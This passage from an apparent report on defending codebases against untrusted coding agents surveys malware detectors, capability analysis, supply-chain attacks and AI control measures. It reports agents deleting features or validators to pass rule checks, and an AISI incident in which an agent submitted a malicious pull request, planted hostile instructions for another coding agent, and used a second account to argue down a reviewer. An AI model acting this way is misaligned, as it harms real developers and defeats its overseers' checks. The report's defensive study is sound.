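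Protecting the rules also does not control how an agent satisfies them. The rule files in Wynter's experiment were read-only, but the largest model, working without the checker's reports, got rid of the problem in 44 of 125 runs by removing the new feature. Wynter owns the company that sells the checker, but these runs did not use it. In two of the Python pull requests, a validator (code that rejects bad input) depended on a layer it was not allowed to use, and agents sometimes deleted the validator. The code then complied with the layering rule but no longer checked its input.

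## How well static analysis detects malicious code and limits what packages can do

Developers of architecture checkers mostly assume that programmers want to follow the design, but developers of malicious-package detectors have to assume that some authors mean harm. npm and PyPI, the main public registries for JavaScript and Python packages, let almost anyone publish code, and attackers use them to spread programs that steal passwords or take over computers. Researchers have collected thousands of malicious packages, so there are good measurements of how static analysis performs against hostile authors. However, most of these authors published whole packages instead of editing someone else's codebase.

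### Eleven detectors on the same npm packages

*How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 tools on 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 popular packages with no known malware. Some tools search the code for fixed patterns. Others run the package, apply a model trained on earlier malware, or use a language model to classify the package. The table shows five of the tools, and its last column is calculated from the published counts.

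| Detector | How it decides | Malicious packages detected | Harmless packages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, static mode | Flags any use of a sensitive operation | 98.7% | 86% |
| GuardDog | Traces data from sensitive sources to the network, among other rules | 89.9% | 2.5% |
| GENIE | Demands strict evidence of a known kind of attack | 46.1% | 0.1% |
| SocketAI | Asks a language model to judge the code alone | 44.4% | 0.7% |
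| IntelGuard | Gives a language model similar known cases for comparison | 93.8% | 1.5% |

Guo and colleagues attribute these differences mainly to the gap between what code can do and what it is for. A build tool and a backdoor may call the same function to start another program. Packj flags every such call, so it misses almost no malware but also flags most harmless packages. GENIE requires so much evidence that it misses more than half of the malware.

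The detectors did best on packages that both collected data and sent it out, catching 85.4% of them on average, because the combination is more suspicious than either step alone. They did much worse on packages that stole login credentials, which use the same functions as legitimate login libraries. Sabotage in a module that already handles logins would probably be hard to detect for the same reason.

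The benchmark may also be an easier test than code written by a capable agent. Four in five of the malicious packages used no techniques to hide what they did. All of them had already been caught, so the results are little evidence of how well the tools detect malware that nobody has found. In 21% of the packages, the attack was entirely in an install script, a command that runs automatically when a developer installs the package, so a tool that reads only the JavaScript could not detect it.

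### Results on newer malware

Detection rates can fall quickly as malware changes. One of the npm tools, a decision tree called SAP trained on older malware, detected 87% of the malicious packages from 2021 but only 39% of those from 2023. Guo and colleagues found that the malware had become simpler. The average malicious package made 12.5 calls to sensitive functions in 2021 and 6.8 in 2023, which made it harder to distinguish from ordinary code. Sabotage by a coding agent could be smaller still, since changing one line of an existing function may be enough.

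IntelGuard detected more than 91% of the malware in every period from 2021 onward. But its developers built its knowledge base from more than 8,000 reports on known threats, and some of those reports may describe attacks in the benchmark. Its steady results are therefore weaker evidence of how well it would detect attacks that nobody has described yet.

*Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports a similar decline on PyPI in a comparison of its detector, PyGuard, with existing tools. GuardDog detected 94% of the malicious packages in the main test set but only 68% in a set of newer ones. The detection rate of PyGuard, which also gives a language model known patterns and cases, fell only from 99% to 94%. Of the 19 malicious packages PyGuard missed in the main set, eight contained no harmful code themselves but imported another package that did. A rule allowing only approved outside packages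 could have stopped those eight.

SocketAI detected 44% of the malware in the npm comparison and 88% in the PyPI comparison. Guo and colleagues had to rebuild it from its published description, and the two tests used different packages and language models, so a single detection score for language models would mean little. Both tests used models from the GPT-4.1 family, which is now old, so detectors that use current models may do better.

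An attacker can also adapt to the detector. Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, automatically rewrote malicious Python packages without changing what they did, and the rewritten versions evaded several leading detectors 87% of the time. Training a detector on rewritten packages made it 2.5 times as robust, though it performed slightly worse on undisguised malware.

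### Why a low false-alarm rate still produces many false alarms

Almost half of the packages in Guo and colleagues' benchmark are malicious. In a real registry, the share is tiny, and this changes what an alarm means. Let *m* be the share of uploads that are malicious, *d* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless uploads that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are genuine is then

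*md* / (*md* + (1 − *m*)*f*).

Montaruli and colleagues set their detector to a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and ran it on 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days, or about 2,485 a day. That rate should produce about 2.5 false alarms a day. The detector found an average of 2.48 malicious packages a day, so *md* is about 0.001, almost the same as *f*. About half of the alarms should therefore be false, even though the detector correctly passes 999 of every 1,000 harmless packages. It actually raised slightly fewer false alarms, 2.18 a day, so 53% of its alarms were genuine. If the false-alarm rate were 1% and the detector found no additional malware, only about 9% of the alarms would be genuine.

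Benchmarks can greatly overstate how reliable a detector's alarms are in practice. In Guo and colleagues' test of Cerebro, another detector, 99% of its alarms were genuine. *Killing Two Birds with One Stone* (2023), which introduced Cerebro, reports a scan of 923,638 newly published package versions. Reviewers confirmed only 799 of 2,230 alarms on npm (36%) and 683 of 3,746 on PyPI (18%). The two tests used different packages, so the comparison isn't exact, but the low share of malware in the registries is probably a major reason for the difference.

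PyPI introduced automatic malware checks in 2020 and switched them off two years later because of false alarms. For *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches*, Vu, Newman and Meyers (2022) interviewed two people from PyPI's maintainer community and an academic researcher. Administrators were willing to spend about 20 minutes a week on malware reports and were already removing about 20 malicious packages a week, so at a minute per report, the genuine cases used up all their time. The scanners in the study wrongly flagged at least 15% of harmless packages. With 20,000 releases a week at the time, a 15% rate would mean 3,000 false alarms a week. The administrators considered even 0.01% too high. They also believed that a sophisticated attacker could always get past such checks, and wanted them only for frequent, crude attacks.

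Newer detectors raise far fewer false alarms. *MalGuard* (2025) reports a scan of 64,348 PyPI uploads that raised 144 alarms, of which reviewers confirmed 113. Most of the false alarms were test packages that used suspicious functions harmlessly. But the volume of uploads is also large, with PyPI receiving more than 3.9 million new files in 2025 (PyPI, 2025).

A single software team has far fewer changes to check than a registry does, so it can use a much more sensitive detector. Montaruli and colleagues also tried their detector at a large company that used 1,596 outside packages. The detector raised only 1.24 false alarms a day when set to tolerate a 10% false-alarm rate. These rates may not hold for application code, which has legitimate reasons to do many things that look suspicious in a small library.

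The team can also be stricter about files that a detector cannot process. *CASHEWS* (2026), a study of detectors that use language models, counts these files as harmless because people could not check them all by hand at npm's scale. A merge gate can hold each one until someone has read it.

### Scanners for accidental vulnerabilities

Many teams already use vulnerability scanners, which look for weaknesses that an outsider could exploit. These scanners either compare the project's packages with a list of known flaws or search the code for common mistakes. They can miss a malicious package because it may have no such weakness. A package designed to read customer records and send them to its author can do so without an exploitable flaw, and a newly published package is unlikely to be on any list. Google (2023) says that managing vulnerabilities is important but does not give "a full picture"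 of whether a package is safe to use.

A vulnerability scanner is more useful than a malware detector when the sabotage is a vulnerability, such as a weakened check on user input. Such a change may need no suspicious operation, which leaves little for a malware detector to find. The scanner may recognize the flaw without having to determine whether it was deliberate.

### What a package is able to do

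Capability analysis lists the privileged operations, or capabilities, that a piece of code can reach, such as opening a file or a network connection. It does not try to determine intent, and leaves people to decide whether the capabilities make sense for that code. For example, one would not expect a data analysis package to need the network, or a logging library to be able to run arbitrary code. Google released an early version of Capslock, a capability analysis tool for the programming language Go, in 2023.

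Capslock works in three steps, and a companion tool adds a fourth:

1. Capslock starts with the functions in Go's standard library that perform privileged operations, and assigns a capability to each, such as `FILES` for reading a file.
2. It builds a call graph of the package and of everything the package depends on.
3. It reports which functions can reach a privileged operation, either directly or through other functions, and shows the chain of calls.
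4. The companion, Google's *capslock-git-diff* (2025), compares two revisions of a repository and lists the capabilities that the newer one adds.

If *K*₁ is the set of capabilities in the old version and *K*₂ the set in the new one, the last step reports *K*₂ \ *K*₁. Suppose the online shop uses an outside package to resize product photos. The old version could only read and write files, but the new one can also open network connections. The comparison reports the network capability, so before reading any of the new code, a reviewer can ask why resizing photos requires it.

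The tool capcheck, from the open-source project git-pkgs, turns this comparison into a merge gate. It records the approved capabilities and fails when the set changes. The record needs the same protection as dependency rules. The site deps.dev, which has information about open-source packages, publishes Capslock's results for Go. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project, describes work on versions of Capslock for Rust and Java.

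Capability analysis and dependency rules catch different changes. Capslock follows calls through every helper package, so it can find a network connection that code reaches through a shared utility folder that no rule covers. But if an agent moves the courier booking into the order page, the shop's interface gains no new capability when indirect ones are counted, because it can already reach the network through the service module. A dependency rule reports the new import at once. Neither check detects the edit that sends card numbers to the courier, since the service module already has network access.

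Google's *Caveats*, part of Capslock's documentation, lists the tool's limits. Capslock assumes every branch of a function can run, so it may report an operation that never happens. It cannot fully analyze reflection, other programs the code starts, unsafe memory access, or code written in C or assembly. In these cases it generally reports the feature as a separate capability instead of silently skipping the code.

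One exception is data races, in which parts of a program use the same variable at the same time without coordination. These can in principle cause any behavior, and Capslock does not flag the code that makes them possible. Capslock also analyzes only the files in a particular build, so a team that ships its program for several operating systems has to run it for each one. According to the documentation, a package with the expected capabilities can still contain deliberately hidden errors.

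### How often new capabilities reveal malicious code

Cesarano, Monperrus and Natella (2025), in *GoLeash*, tested Capslock against malicious code that they inserted into five large Go programs, including Kubernetes, which many companies use to run their cloud software. In one experiment, the code collected system information and sent it to a remote server, and they inserted it into one package at a time. A tool detected the code if the code needed a capability that the tool had not already attributed to that package.

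Capslock detected the code in 176 (61%) of the 288 packages that both it and the researchers' own tool could analyze. The researchers attribute the misses to gaps in Capslock's call graph and to its broad categories, which meant that many packages already had the capabilities the inserted code needed. For instance, Capslock counts reading and writing files as the same capability. It did slightly better on packages that the programs included but did not use during the test, detecting the code in 725 of 1,056 (69%).

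These figures are the closest available estimate of how well a capability comparison would work as a merge gate. They cover one type of attack, placed in packages without regard to what those packages could already do. An untrusted agent could choose a package that already has the capabilities its attack needs, and the detection rate there would be close to zero. Reviewers also have the best reason to watch those packages.

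### Blocking an operation while the program runs

Capslock reports which operations code can reach, but it doesn't stop the code from performing them. A merge gate can reject a change, but code that gets past the gate runs with whatever permissions the program has. Runtime enforcement blocks the operation itself, so it can work even when static analysis has missed the path to that operation.

Cesarano and colleagues' tool, GoLeash, enforces a separate policy for each package. It first observes the program in a trusted environment and records which requests each package makes to the operating system. In production, GoLeash traces each request to the responsible package and can stop the program if that package's policy does not allow the request. The researchers added malicious code to five programs, creating 3,265 versions. GoLeash detected an average of 98% of the malicious versions, compared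 with 32% for a single policy covering the whole program. A single policy lets malicious code in any package do whatever another package legitimately does.

Disguising the malicious code made little difference to GoLeash's detection rate, which averaged between 92% and 100%, because the code still had to make requests to the operating system. GoLeash increased the processor time for each request the servers handled by 1.3% to 5.1%. It raised no false alarms, but the researchers used the same workload to learn the policies and to test for false alarms, so this is weak evidence of how often it would interrupt legitimate code. The malicious code was synthetic, though modeled on real attacks. Like Capslock, GoLeash may miss malicious code that stays within its package's existing permissions.

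Deno, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser, applies permissions to a whole process. It denies access to files and the network unless the user grants it, and the user can limit a grant to particular folders or addresses. If the shop ran as one Deno process, the team could allow connections only to its couriers and banks, and Deno would block data sent anywhere else. But the interface module would have the same permissions as the service module. *PermRust* (2025) makes the same criticism of operating system restrictions, which apply equally to every library in a program. The team could run the interface as a separate process without network access, but connecting it to the service would then take more work.

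### Permissions for each package

LavaMoat, a tool for JavaScript, gives every package its own permissions. It runs each package in a separate compartment, where the package can use only what other code passes to it or what a policy file allows. The photo package in the shop might get access to files but not to the network. LavaMoat can generate the policy from the application, and developers then inspect it and add or remove permissions.

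Generating the policy saves a lot of work, but the generated policy records what the code needs, including anything malicious already there. If an agent adds a network call to the photo package and someone regenerates the policy without reading it, the new policy may allow the call. People therefore need to review the differences between the old and new policies.

LavaMoat also turns off install scripts by default and lets developers list the ones to allow. This simple measure guards against a very common attack, since 72% of the malicious packages in Guo and colleagues' benchmark used an install script. It doesn't require judging whether a script is malicious.

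Object-capability languages have a similar idea built in. In an ordinary language, any function can usually open a network connection by calling the standard library. In an object-capability language, a function needs an object that represents the permission, and it can only get that object from code that already has it. The shop's main program could give the network object only to the service module. The service module could then give the interface an object that can only book a courier for a given order number. Reviewers can see which code has network access by tracing where these objects are passed.

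*PermRust* names Joule, E and Pony as languages of this kind. It reports that Joule and E run more slowly and that Pony does not allow global variables. A team is unlikely to rewrite an existing product in one of them, but it can adopt part of the approach in an ordinary language by writing functions that accept an object with limited access instead of opening files or connections themselves. deps.dev recommends this for Go packages. Unless something enforces this convention, an untrusted agent can ignore it by calling the standard library directly.

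### Why Java withdrew its Security Manager

Java had a built-in permission system, the Security Manager, from its first version. It checked sensitive operations while a program ran, and an administrator could give code from different sources different permissions. Java's developers deprecated it for removal in Java 17 (2021), and nobody can turn it on since Java 24. Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled* explains that Java now ignores the related settings and no longer includes the system policy file.

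*New candidate JEP* (Reinhold, 2024) summarized the maintainers' reasons for disabling Java's Security Manager. It had not been the main way of securing Java programs on users' computers for many years, developers had rarely used it to secure servers, and it took a lot of work to maintain. The maintainers expected that disabling it would not affect the vast majority of applications.

These reasons concern use and upkeep, so they do not rule out permissions within a program. But they suggest that a detailed permission system will not last if few people are willing to write and maintain its policies. The newer tools reduce that work by generating policies automatically. GoLeash's policy for Kubernetes covers 441 packages, but half of them use three capabilities or fewer, so a person could realistically review it. The Java experience gives reason to doubt that teams would keep doing such reviews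 for years.

### When a module boundary becomes a security boundary

In most programming languages, module boundaries only organize code. If the checker misses a forbidden reference, the code still runs.

The boundary becomes a security boundary when the running system prevents code on one side from using anything the other side has not given it. Code in the interface must have no other way to open a connection, whether through the standard library, an outside package, or code in another language. It also must not be able to change the service module or anything both modules rely on. JavaScript packages, for example, normally share built-in objects, which any package can change for all the others. *SES*, the technology beneath LavaMoat, freezes these objects so that no package can change them.

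As with a dependency rule, the protection depends on how narrow the service module's functions are. The enforcement also has to be outside the control of the code it restricts. For example, Cesarano and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot alter the operating system or GoLeash itself.

An enforced boundary makes it much safer for reviewers to concentrate on the shop's 40 service and network files, because a connection that the checker missed in the other 960 files would still fail when the code ran. The static check is still useful because it reports the problem before the merge, with a clearer explanation than a production failure would give.

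Neither one protects the 40 files themselves. An agent that can edit the service module writes code that runs with that module's permissions, however well the system separates it from the rest. The team could let agents work freely in the other 960 files and require a person to approve every change to the 40 and to the permission policy. This would work best if the modules with permissions stayed small and rarely changed. The team has to design the architecture that way before any tool can enforce it.

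## What software supply-chain attacks show

A merge gate examines proposed changes to a repository's source code. After that, a build system turns the source into a finished program, someone publishes it, and users download it along with the outside packages it needs. An attacker can add harmful code at any of these stages, and a rule about source dependencies covers only some of them. Past attacks show which stages attackers have used and how people discovered the attacks.

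### SolarWinds and the build system

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, software that organizations use to monitor and manage their networks. Intruders broke into the company as early as January 2019, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the US Government Accountability Office. The intruders, whom the federal government later identified as the Russian Foreign Intelligence Service, used Orion to get into the networks of several federal agencies. An estimated 18,000 customers received compromised Orion software, according to HSToday.

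In December 2020, SolarWinds told US regulators that it believed the harmful code came from a compromise of Orion's build system and was not in the source repository. A conformance check on that repository would have correctly passed, because the source code was clean.

Some checkers, such as ArchUnit, read compiled code rather than source code, so a team could run one on the finished program to cover the build as well. This might not have helped here, because a network management product has good reasons to contact other computers, and any rule on network access would have to allow such contact in many places.

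ChannelE2E's *SolarWinds Orion Hack* credits the security company FireEye with discovering the attack. FireEye, which used Orion, found the tampered software while investigating a break-in to its own network, almost two years after the first intrusion at SolarWinds.

### A new dependency in event-stream

In 2018, a new contributor to event-stream, a widely used JavaScript package, made a series of useful changes, gained the original author's trust and took over ownership, according to CNCF TAG Security's *The event-stream vulnerability*. That September, the new owner released a version that depended on another package, flatmap-stream, which contained the malicious code. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) reports that the attack targeted one bitcoin wallet application, Copay, and that most developers who installed the package were unaffected.

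The harmful change here was a new dependency, so a dependency rule could have examined it. If event-stream's own repository had allowed only approved outside packages, the attacker, who owned the repository, could have approved the new one. The attacker could not have changed the same rule in projects that used event-stream. But a check that read only those projects' import statements would still have passed, because they had no reason to import flatmap-stream themselves. The rule would have had to cover every package a project installs, including indirect dependencies.

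Such a rule would have reported an unfamiliar name for someone to investigate. JavaScript projects often acquire new indirect packages in routine updates, so a busy reviewer might have approved this one too. But a closer look would probably have revealed the malicious code. Snyk's *malicious code found in npm package event stream* reports that the dependency went undetected for two and a half months, until a user named Ayrton Sparling reported it as suspicious on November 20. People then quickly recognized it as malicious. The discovery began in October, when a developer investigated an odd warning message in a different program. npm's security team was told on November 26.

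### A trusted maintainer at XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that many Linux distributions include. According to TechTarget, one of its maintainers compromised the project over two years and created a backdoor that could give outsiders access to affected systems.

Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that one portion of the backdoor was only in the release archives, the bundles of files that distributions download. A check on the public repository could not have examined that portion. The rest was in the repository, but not as a forbidden import or call in the library's source, so a dependency rule would not have flagged it. A trusted maintainer may also be able to change the rules.

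A dependency rule might have been more useful to the distributions. The backdoor was serious because it could reach OpenSSH, the program that handles remote logins on most Linux servers. OpenSSH does not use XZ itself, but Debian and several other distributions had modified it to use a system library that did. A rule allowing the login program to load only a short list of libraries, directly or indirectly, would have exposed that chain before the attack, while XZ was still harmless. The check would not have detected the backdoor, but removing the chain would have kept this particular backdoor out of the login program. Architecture can therefore limit damage from code that nobody suspects, though it's doubtful that anyone would have singled out a compression library in advance.

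Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor after noticing that logins on a development version of Debian were using a lot of processor time and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. He first suspected that someone had compromised Debian's copy of the package, then traced the problem to XZ itself.

### A worm that published to npm

In September 2025, a self-replicating worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm by using maintainers' stolen credentials to publish altered versions of their packages. Developers and security companies noticed the suspicious releases within days, and GitHub, which owns npm, removed more than 500 compromised packages. A second wave followed in November.

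The altered versions went straight to the registry, so a merge gate in a package's repository would have had no proposed change to examine. A dependency rule in the projects that used these packages would not have helped much either. The altered versions kept the same names, so a list of approved names would have let them through. A project that accepted only approved exact versions would have been safe until someone approved an altered one. Blocking install scripts, as LavaMoat does by default, would probably have protected more people than any dependency rule, because the worm relied on them to run.

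### The AI Security Institute's incident

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. The test measured how well agents from several companies could break into simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

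Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) explains that the agent mistakenly thought it could reach its simulated target through a real developer's two projects. It opened a malicious pull request on one, myNetwork, and left hostile instructions on the other for the developer's own coding agent to read. If those instructions had worked, an outsider could have turned the developer's trusted agent into an untrusted one.

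The pull request is the case closest to what a merge gate is built for, because the harmful code was a proposed source change that someone else had to accept. A dependency rule, if the project had one, would have checked the change, but we can only guess whether the change would have failed. Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report in which the request is presented as a crash fix. Crash fixes seldom need new privileged operations, so a rule confining such operations to a few modules might have exposed the harmful code. Comparing the project's capabilities before and after the change might also have exposed it. Either check could have missed it if the edited file already had the access the code needed. Ghimire and Damian also found that few projects have a checkable dependency rule in their context files.

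People caught the attack instead. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the developer that the request contained malware. The agent argued back and used a second account to support its argument. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him doubt his conclusion and that he had not realized he was arguing with an AI agent. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious, and the developer closed the request.

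AISI found out separately on July 28, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff soon discovered the pull request and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general monitoring because the institute had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran.

AISI attaches several caveats to these results. The agents had not broken out of their test environment; AISI had deliberately given them open internet access. It had also switched off the filters that developers use to prevent misuse in cyberattacks, and the public cannot get the models without those filters. There were few events, and the institute could not say how likely the same behavior would be elsewhere. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe it had to go beyond the task's intended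 scope to solve it, but some agents acted this way even with the right instructions. Nobody had told the agents to deceive people or explicitly told them not to.

The investigation found no resulting real-world harm. AISI nevertheless judged that several attempts came close to succeeding, and that alert people had stopped them rather than a technical safeguard that would reliably stop a more capable agent. The details support that judgment, since a student who happened to look at the request had to trust his own analysis over two accounts that said he was wrong.

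It remains unclear whether the agent knew that it was attacking real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5. Anthropic itself assessed the behavior as severe, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026).

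This agent was trying to finish its assigned task, but it still behaved much like a human attacker. The agent's beliefs make little difference to the code it submits, so people defending a codebase can't limit their attention to agents with hidden aims or hostile instructions.

### A tampered coding agent extension

Attackers can also target the coding agent's software. Cursor is a code editor with its own marketplace for extensions, including one for Claude Code. On October 29, 2026, the marketplace distributed a tampered version of that extension for about 11 hours. Cursor's *Security notice* estimates that at most 5,000 users were affected. According to the notice, the company removed the extension immediately upon detection. The notice does not identify who first noticed the tampering.

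The attack began when an attacker obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks AI, a supplier it used to train and run models. CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026) reports that the key gave access to old records of coding agent sessions, mostly from 2025. Some of these records still contained credentials, which the attacker used to enter more of Cursor's systems. According to a Cursor statement quoted in Rojas's *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (2026), the attacker then put the tampered copies directly on the cache that served the marketplace. Anthropic's own releases were unaffected. Mistakes in the malicious code and missing administrator rights limited the damage on most machines.

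Dependency rules in a user's project would not have covered this change, because an editor extension isn't part of the project's code. The copies also used the real extension's identifier, so a list of approved extensions would not have blocked them. Once tampered software is running on a developer's computer, neither the agent nor any check on that computer is reliable. A merge gate on a separate machine would still check whatever code the compromised computer submitted. This is a strong practical reason to repeat checks at the gate, even when the team trusts the agent's model.

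Data can also leak through an agent's logs. The credentials leaked from session records, which stored what agents and users had done, and a check on source code doesn't read those records.

### What provenance adds

In the SolarWinds, XZ and npm worm cases, users received software that differed from the source code in the public or official repository. An architecture check establishes a fact about source code, but users run a finished file. The result applies to that file only if the file matches what the approved build process produces from the checked source code. Provenance and reproducible builds provide evidence of this match.

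Provenance is a record of where a file came from and how someone built it. The best-known framework for it is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which the Open Source Security Foundation maintains. In a typical case, it works as follows:

1. A build service fetches a particular version of the source code and builds the program.
2. The service computes a cryptographic hash of the finished file.
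3. It writes a statement that links the hash to the source version, the build instructions and the service itself, then signs the statement.
4. Before installing the file, the user's software checks the signature and the hash. It also checks that the source repository and build service are the ones it expects.

The last step is essential, because a signed record that nobody compares with an expectation stops nothing.

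SLSA's build track has three levels above Level 0. Level 1 requires only that provenance, a record of where the program came from, exists, so an attacker could easily forge it. Level 2 requires a hosted build service that signs the record. Level 3 requires the service to isolate builds from one another and to keep the signing key away from the project's build instructions. A coding agent that can edit those instructions, as Codex could in Lopopolo's repository, could still change what a Level 3 build does, but it should not be able to forge the record.

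A newer source track covers how changes get into the repository. Its highest level requires two trusted people to agree to each change, which addresses a problem that build provenance does not.

### What reproducible builds add

A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source code, build environment and instructions gets the same file, bit for bit. An independent party can then rebuild the program and compare the two files. If they differ, either someone has changed something or the build was not reproducible. Developers have to remove harmless sources of variation, such as the time of the build, before a difference is good evidence of tampering.

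SLSA does not require reproducible builds. Users who rely on provenance have to trust the build service that signed it, while those who rely on an independent rebuild have to trust that the same attacker did not compromise both builders. SolarWinds has since started building its software in parallel in separate environments and comparing the results, which is similar to an independent rebuild.

The table applies both measures to the attacks. These are judgments about what would probably have happened, since nobody tested them.

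| Case | Provenance checked by users | Independent rebuild from the repository |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | Little help if the attacker controlled the service that signed it | Would probably reveal a difference |
| event-stream | Little help, since the attacker owned the packages | Could reveal published files that differ from the repository |
| XZ Utils | Could reveal that an archive did not come straight from the repository | Could reveal the portion found only in the archives |
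| npm worm | Could reveal releases made outside a project's usual build service | Would probably reveal a difference |
| AISI pull request | No help once someone merged the code | No help once someone merged the code |
| Cursor extension | Could reveal copies that Anthropic had not built | Possible only for someone with the extension's source |

The pull request row is the most relevant to a coding agent working inside a company. If a reviewer had merged it, the build service would have built the malicious code correctly and signed an accurate record of doing so. An independent builder would have produced the same malicious file. Neither measure tests whether the source code is safe, so they can't replace a check at the merge gate. But without them, a team could confine network access to a few carefully reviewed modules and still ship a program with an unapproved connection that someone added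 during the build.

Reproducible builds can also miss tampering. If both builders use the same tampered compiler or download the same tampered third-party package, they can produce identical tampered files.

### What case reports leave unknown

Known attacks are the ones that somebody found, often by luck. Freund found the xz backdoor after noticing slow logins, and the event-stream attack was discovered after a developer investigated an odd warning. A quieter attack might have lasted much longer. AISI apparently takes this possibility seriously, because it began auditing its past evaluations for similar unnoticed behavior.

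Discovery also affects which kinds of attack appear common. Suppose attackers plant 100 backdoors in public packages and 100 in companies' private code, and half of the public ones are found but only 5% of the private ones. Incident reports would then describe 50 attacks on public packages and 5 on private code, even though both were equally frequent. Thousands of people use and inspect popular packages, so backdoors in public packages are probably more likely to be found. The most important case for this report is sabotage of a private codebase by an agent with permission to edit it, and none of the supply-chain attacks discussed here is an example of that.

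Famous attacks can also make checks look less effective than they are, because most are attacks that existing checks did not stop. If a merge gate rejects a harmful change, the team may fix or discard it without learning that it was deliberate, and no incident report follows. Famous attacks can therefore show that a kind of check has gaps, but not how many attacks it has prevented.

Early accounts also change. Copay first said that no public release of its wallet contained the malicious code, and later confirmed that versions 5.0.2 through 5.1.0 did. Cursor at first named one tampered version of the extension and later added another. Sources also differ on the date of the event-stream release, which npm gives as September 9 and CNCF TAG Security as September 4. Sometimes the evidence no longer exists. GAO found that federal agencies had preserved different amounts of data, which limited what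 investigators could collect.

Where an attack entered and whether a particular check reads that kind of file are usually matters of fact, but whether the check would have stopped the attack is an inference. It assumes that someone had already written the right rule, that a reviewer would have taken the alarm seriously, and that the attacker would not have adapted. The last assumption is especially weak for XZ, because the attacker spent two years on the project and had plenty of time to learn its rules.

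## How architecture checks compare with monitoring, review and isolation

An attacker with enough time can learn a project's rules, so a team that worries about an untrusted agent will want safeguards besides an architecture check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, lists monitoring of the company's internal use of its models, reviews of pull requests, and sandboxing, which means running an agent in an environment that limits what it can reach. These are all forms of AI control.

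### What the main measures do

Monitoring usually means that a second AI model reads what the agent does. The monitor may read the agent's commands, their results and its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that good monitoring can reveal mistakes, unauthorized actions and unsanctioned strategies, but warns that the limits of many techniques are poorly understood.

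An earlier Anthropic risk report, on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes monitoring inside the company, most of which happens after the model has acted. Automated monitors flag about 1% of the traffic they cover, a second stage filters out most of the flags, and researchers read around 50 records a week. Anthropic argues that a model that attacked once would probably try again, giving the monitors several chances to catch it. This is a reasonable defense against harm that people can undo, but a poor one when a single act could cause irreversible harm.

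Reading the chain of thought works only as long as models write down what they are planning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that this access to a model's reasoning is fragile and that technical and commercial pressures could end it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

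Human review is the traditional safeguard for code. According to the Mythos Preview report, people at Anthropic review code before it enters the shared codebases. These hold most of the important code for building models and running infrastructure, but only some of the research code. A Claude model also checks proposed changes for common errors, obvious security flaws, and differences between what a change is supposed to do and what it does.

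Limits on access reduce the damage an agent can do if every other safeguard fails, and they don't require anyone to recognize an attack. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides risk into the likelihood of a failure and the harm it could cause. Better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but the potential harm grows as agents gain more access. Willison (2026) quotes the post's example of credentials, which cannot leak from a sandbox they never enter, whatever the agent or an attacker tries.

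InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that the company prefers fixed limits on files, networks and running programs over relying only on permission prompts or the model's restraint. But Anthropic had to revise its designs after failures, some of them along routes where it allowed data to leave. Dependency rules have the same weakness along the connections they permit. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) adds that people can't contain what they can't see, and that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind AI's capabilities.

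Invariant testing, as Anthropic calls it, is the closest thing in these reports to an architecture check. For example, if two machines are not supposed to exchange network traffic, an automatic test confirms that they can't. Like a dependency rule, the test states a forbidden connection in advance and gives a definite answer. But it tests what the infrastructure permits, whereas a dependency rule checks references in source code. Anthropic says such tests make mistakes and malice easier to notice, but doesn't report how many of either they have caught.

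Outside assessments of these safeguards are still rare. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

### The measures side by side

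The table compares typical versions of each measure.

| | Architecture check | Monitoring by models | Human review | Limits on access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What it examines** | Dependencies in the code | The agent's actions, its written reasoning, or its proposed changes | Proposed changes and records that monitors flag | Requests that the agent or program makes while running |
| **What it assumes about the agent** | It can't edit the rules, the checker or the gate | It doesn't know the monitor's gaps well enough to use them | It can't deceive reviewers or bury them in work | It can't break out, or do serious harm with the access it has |
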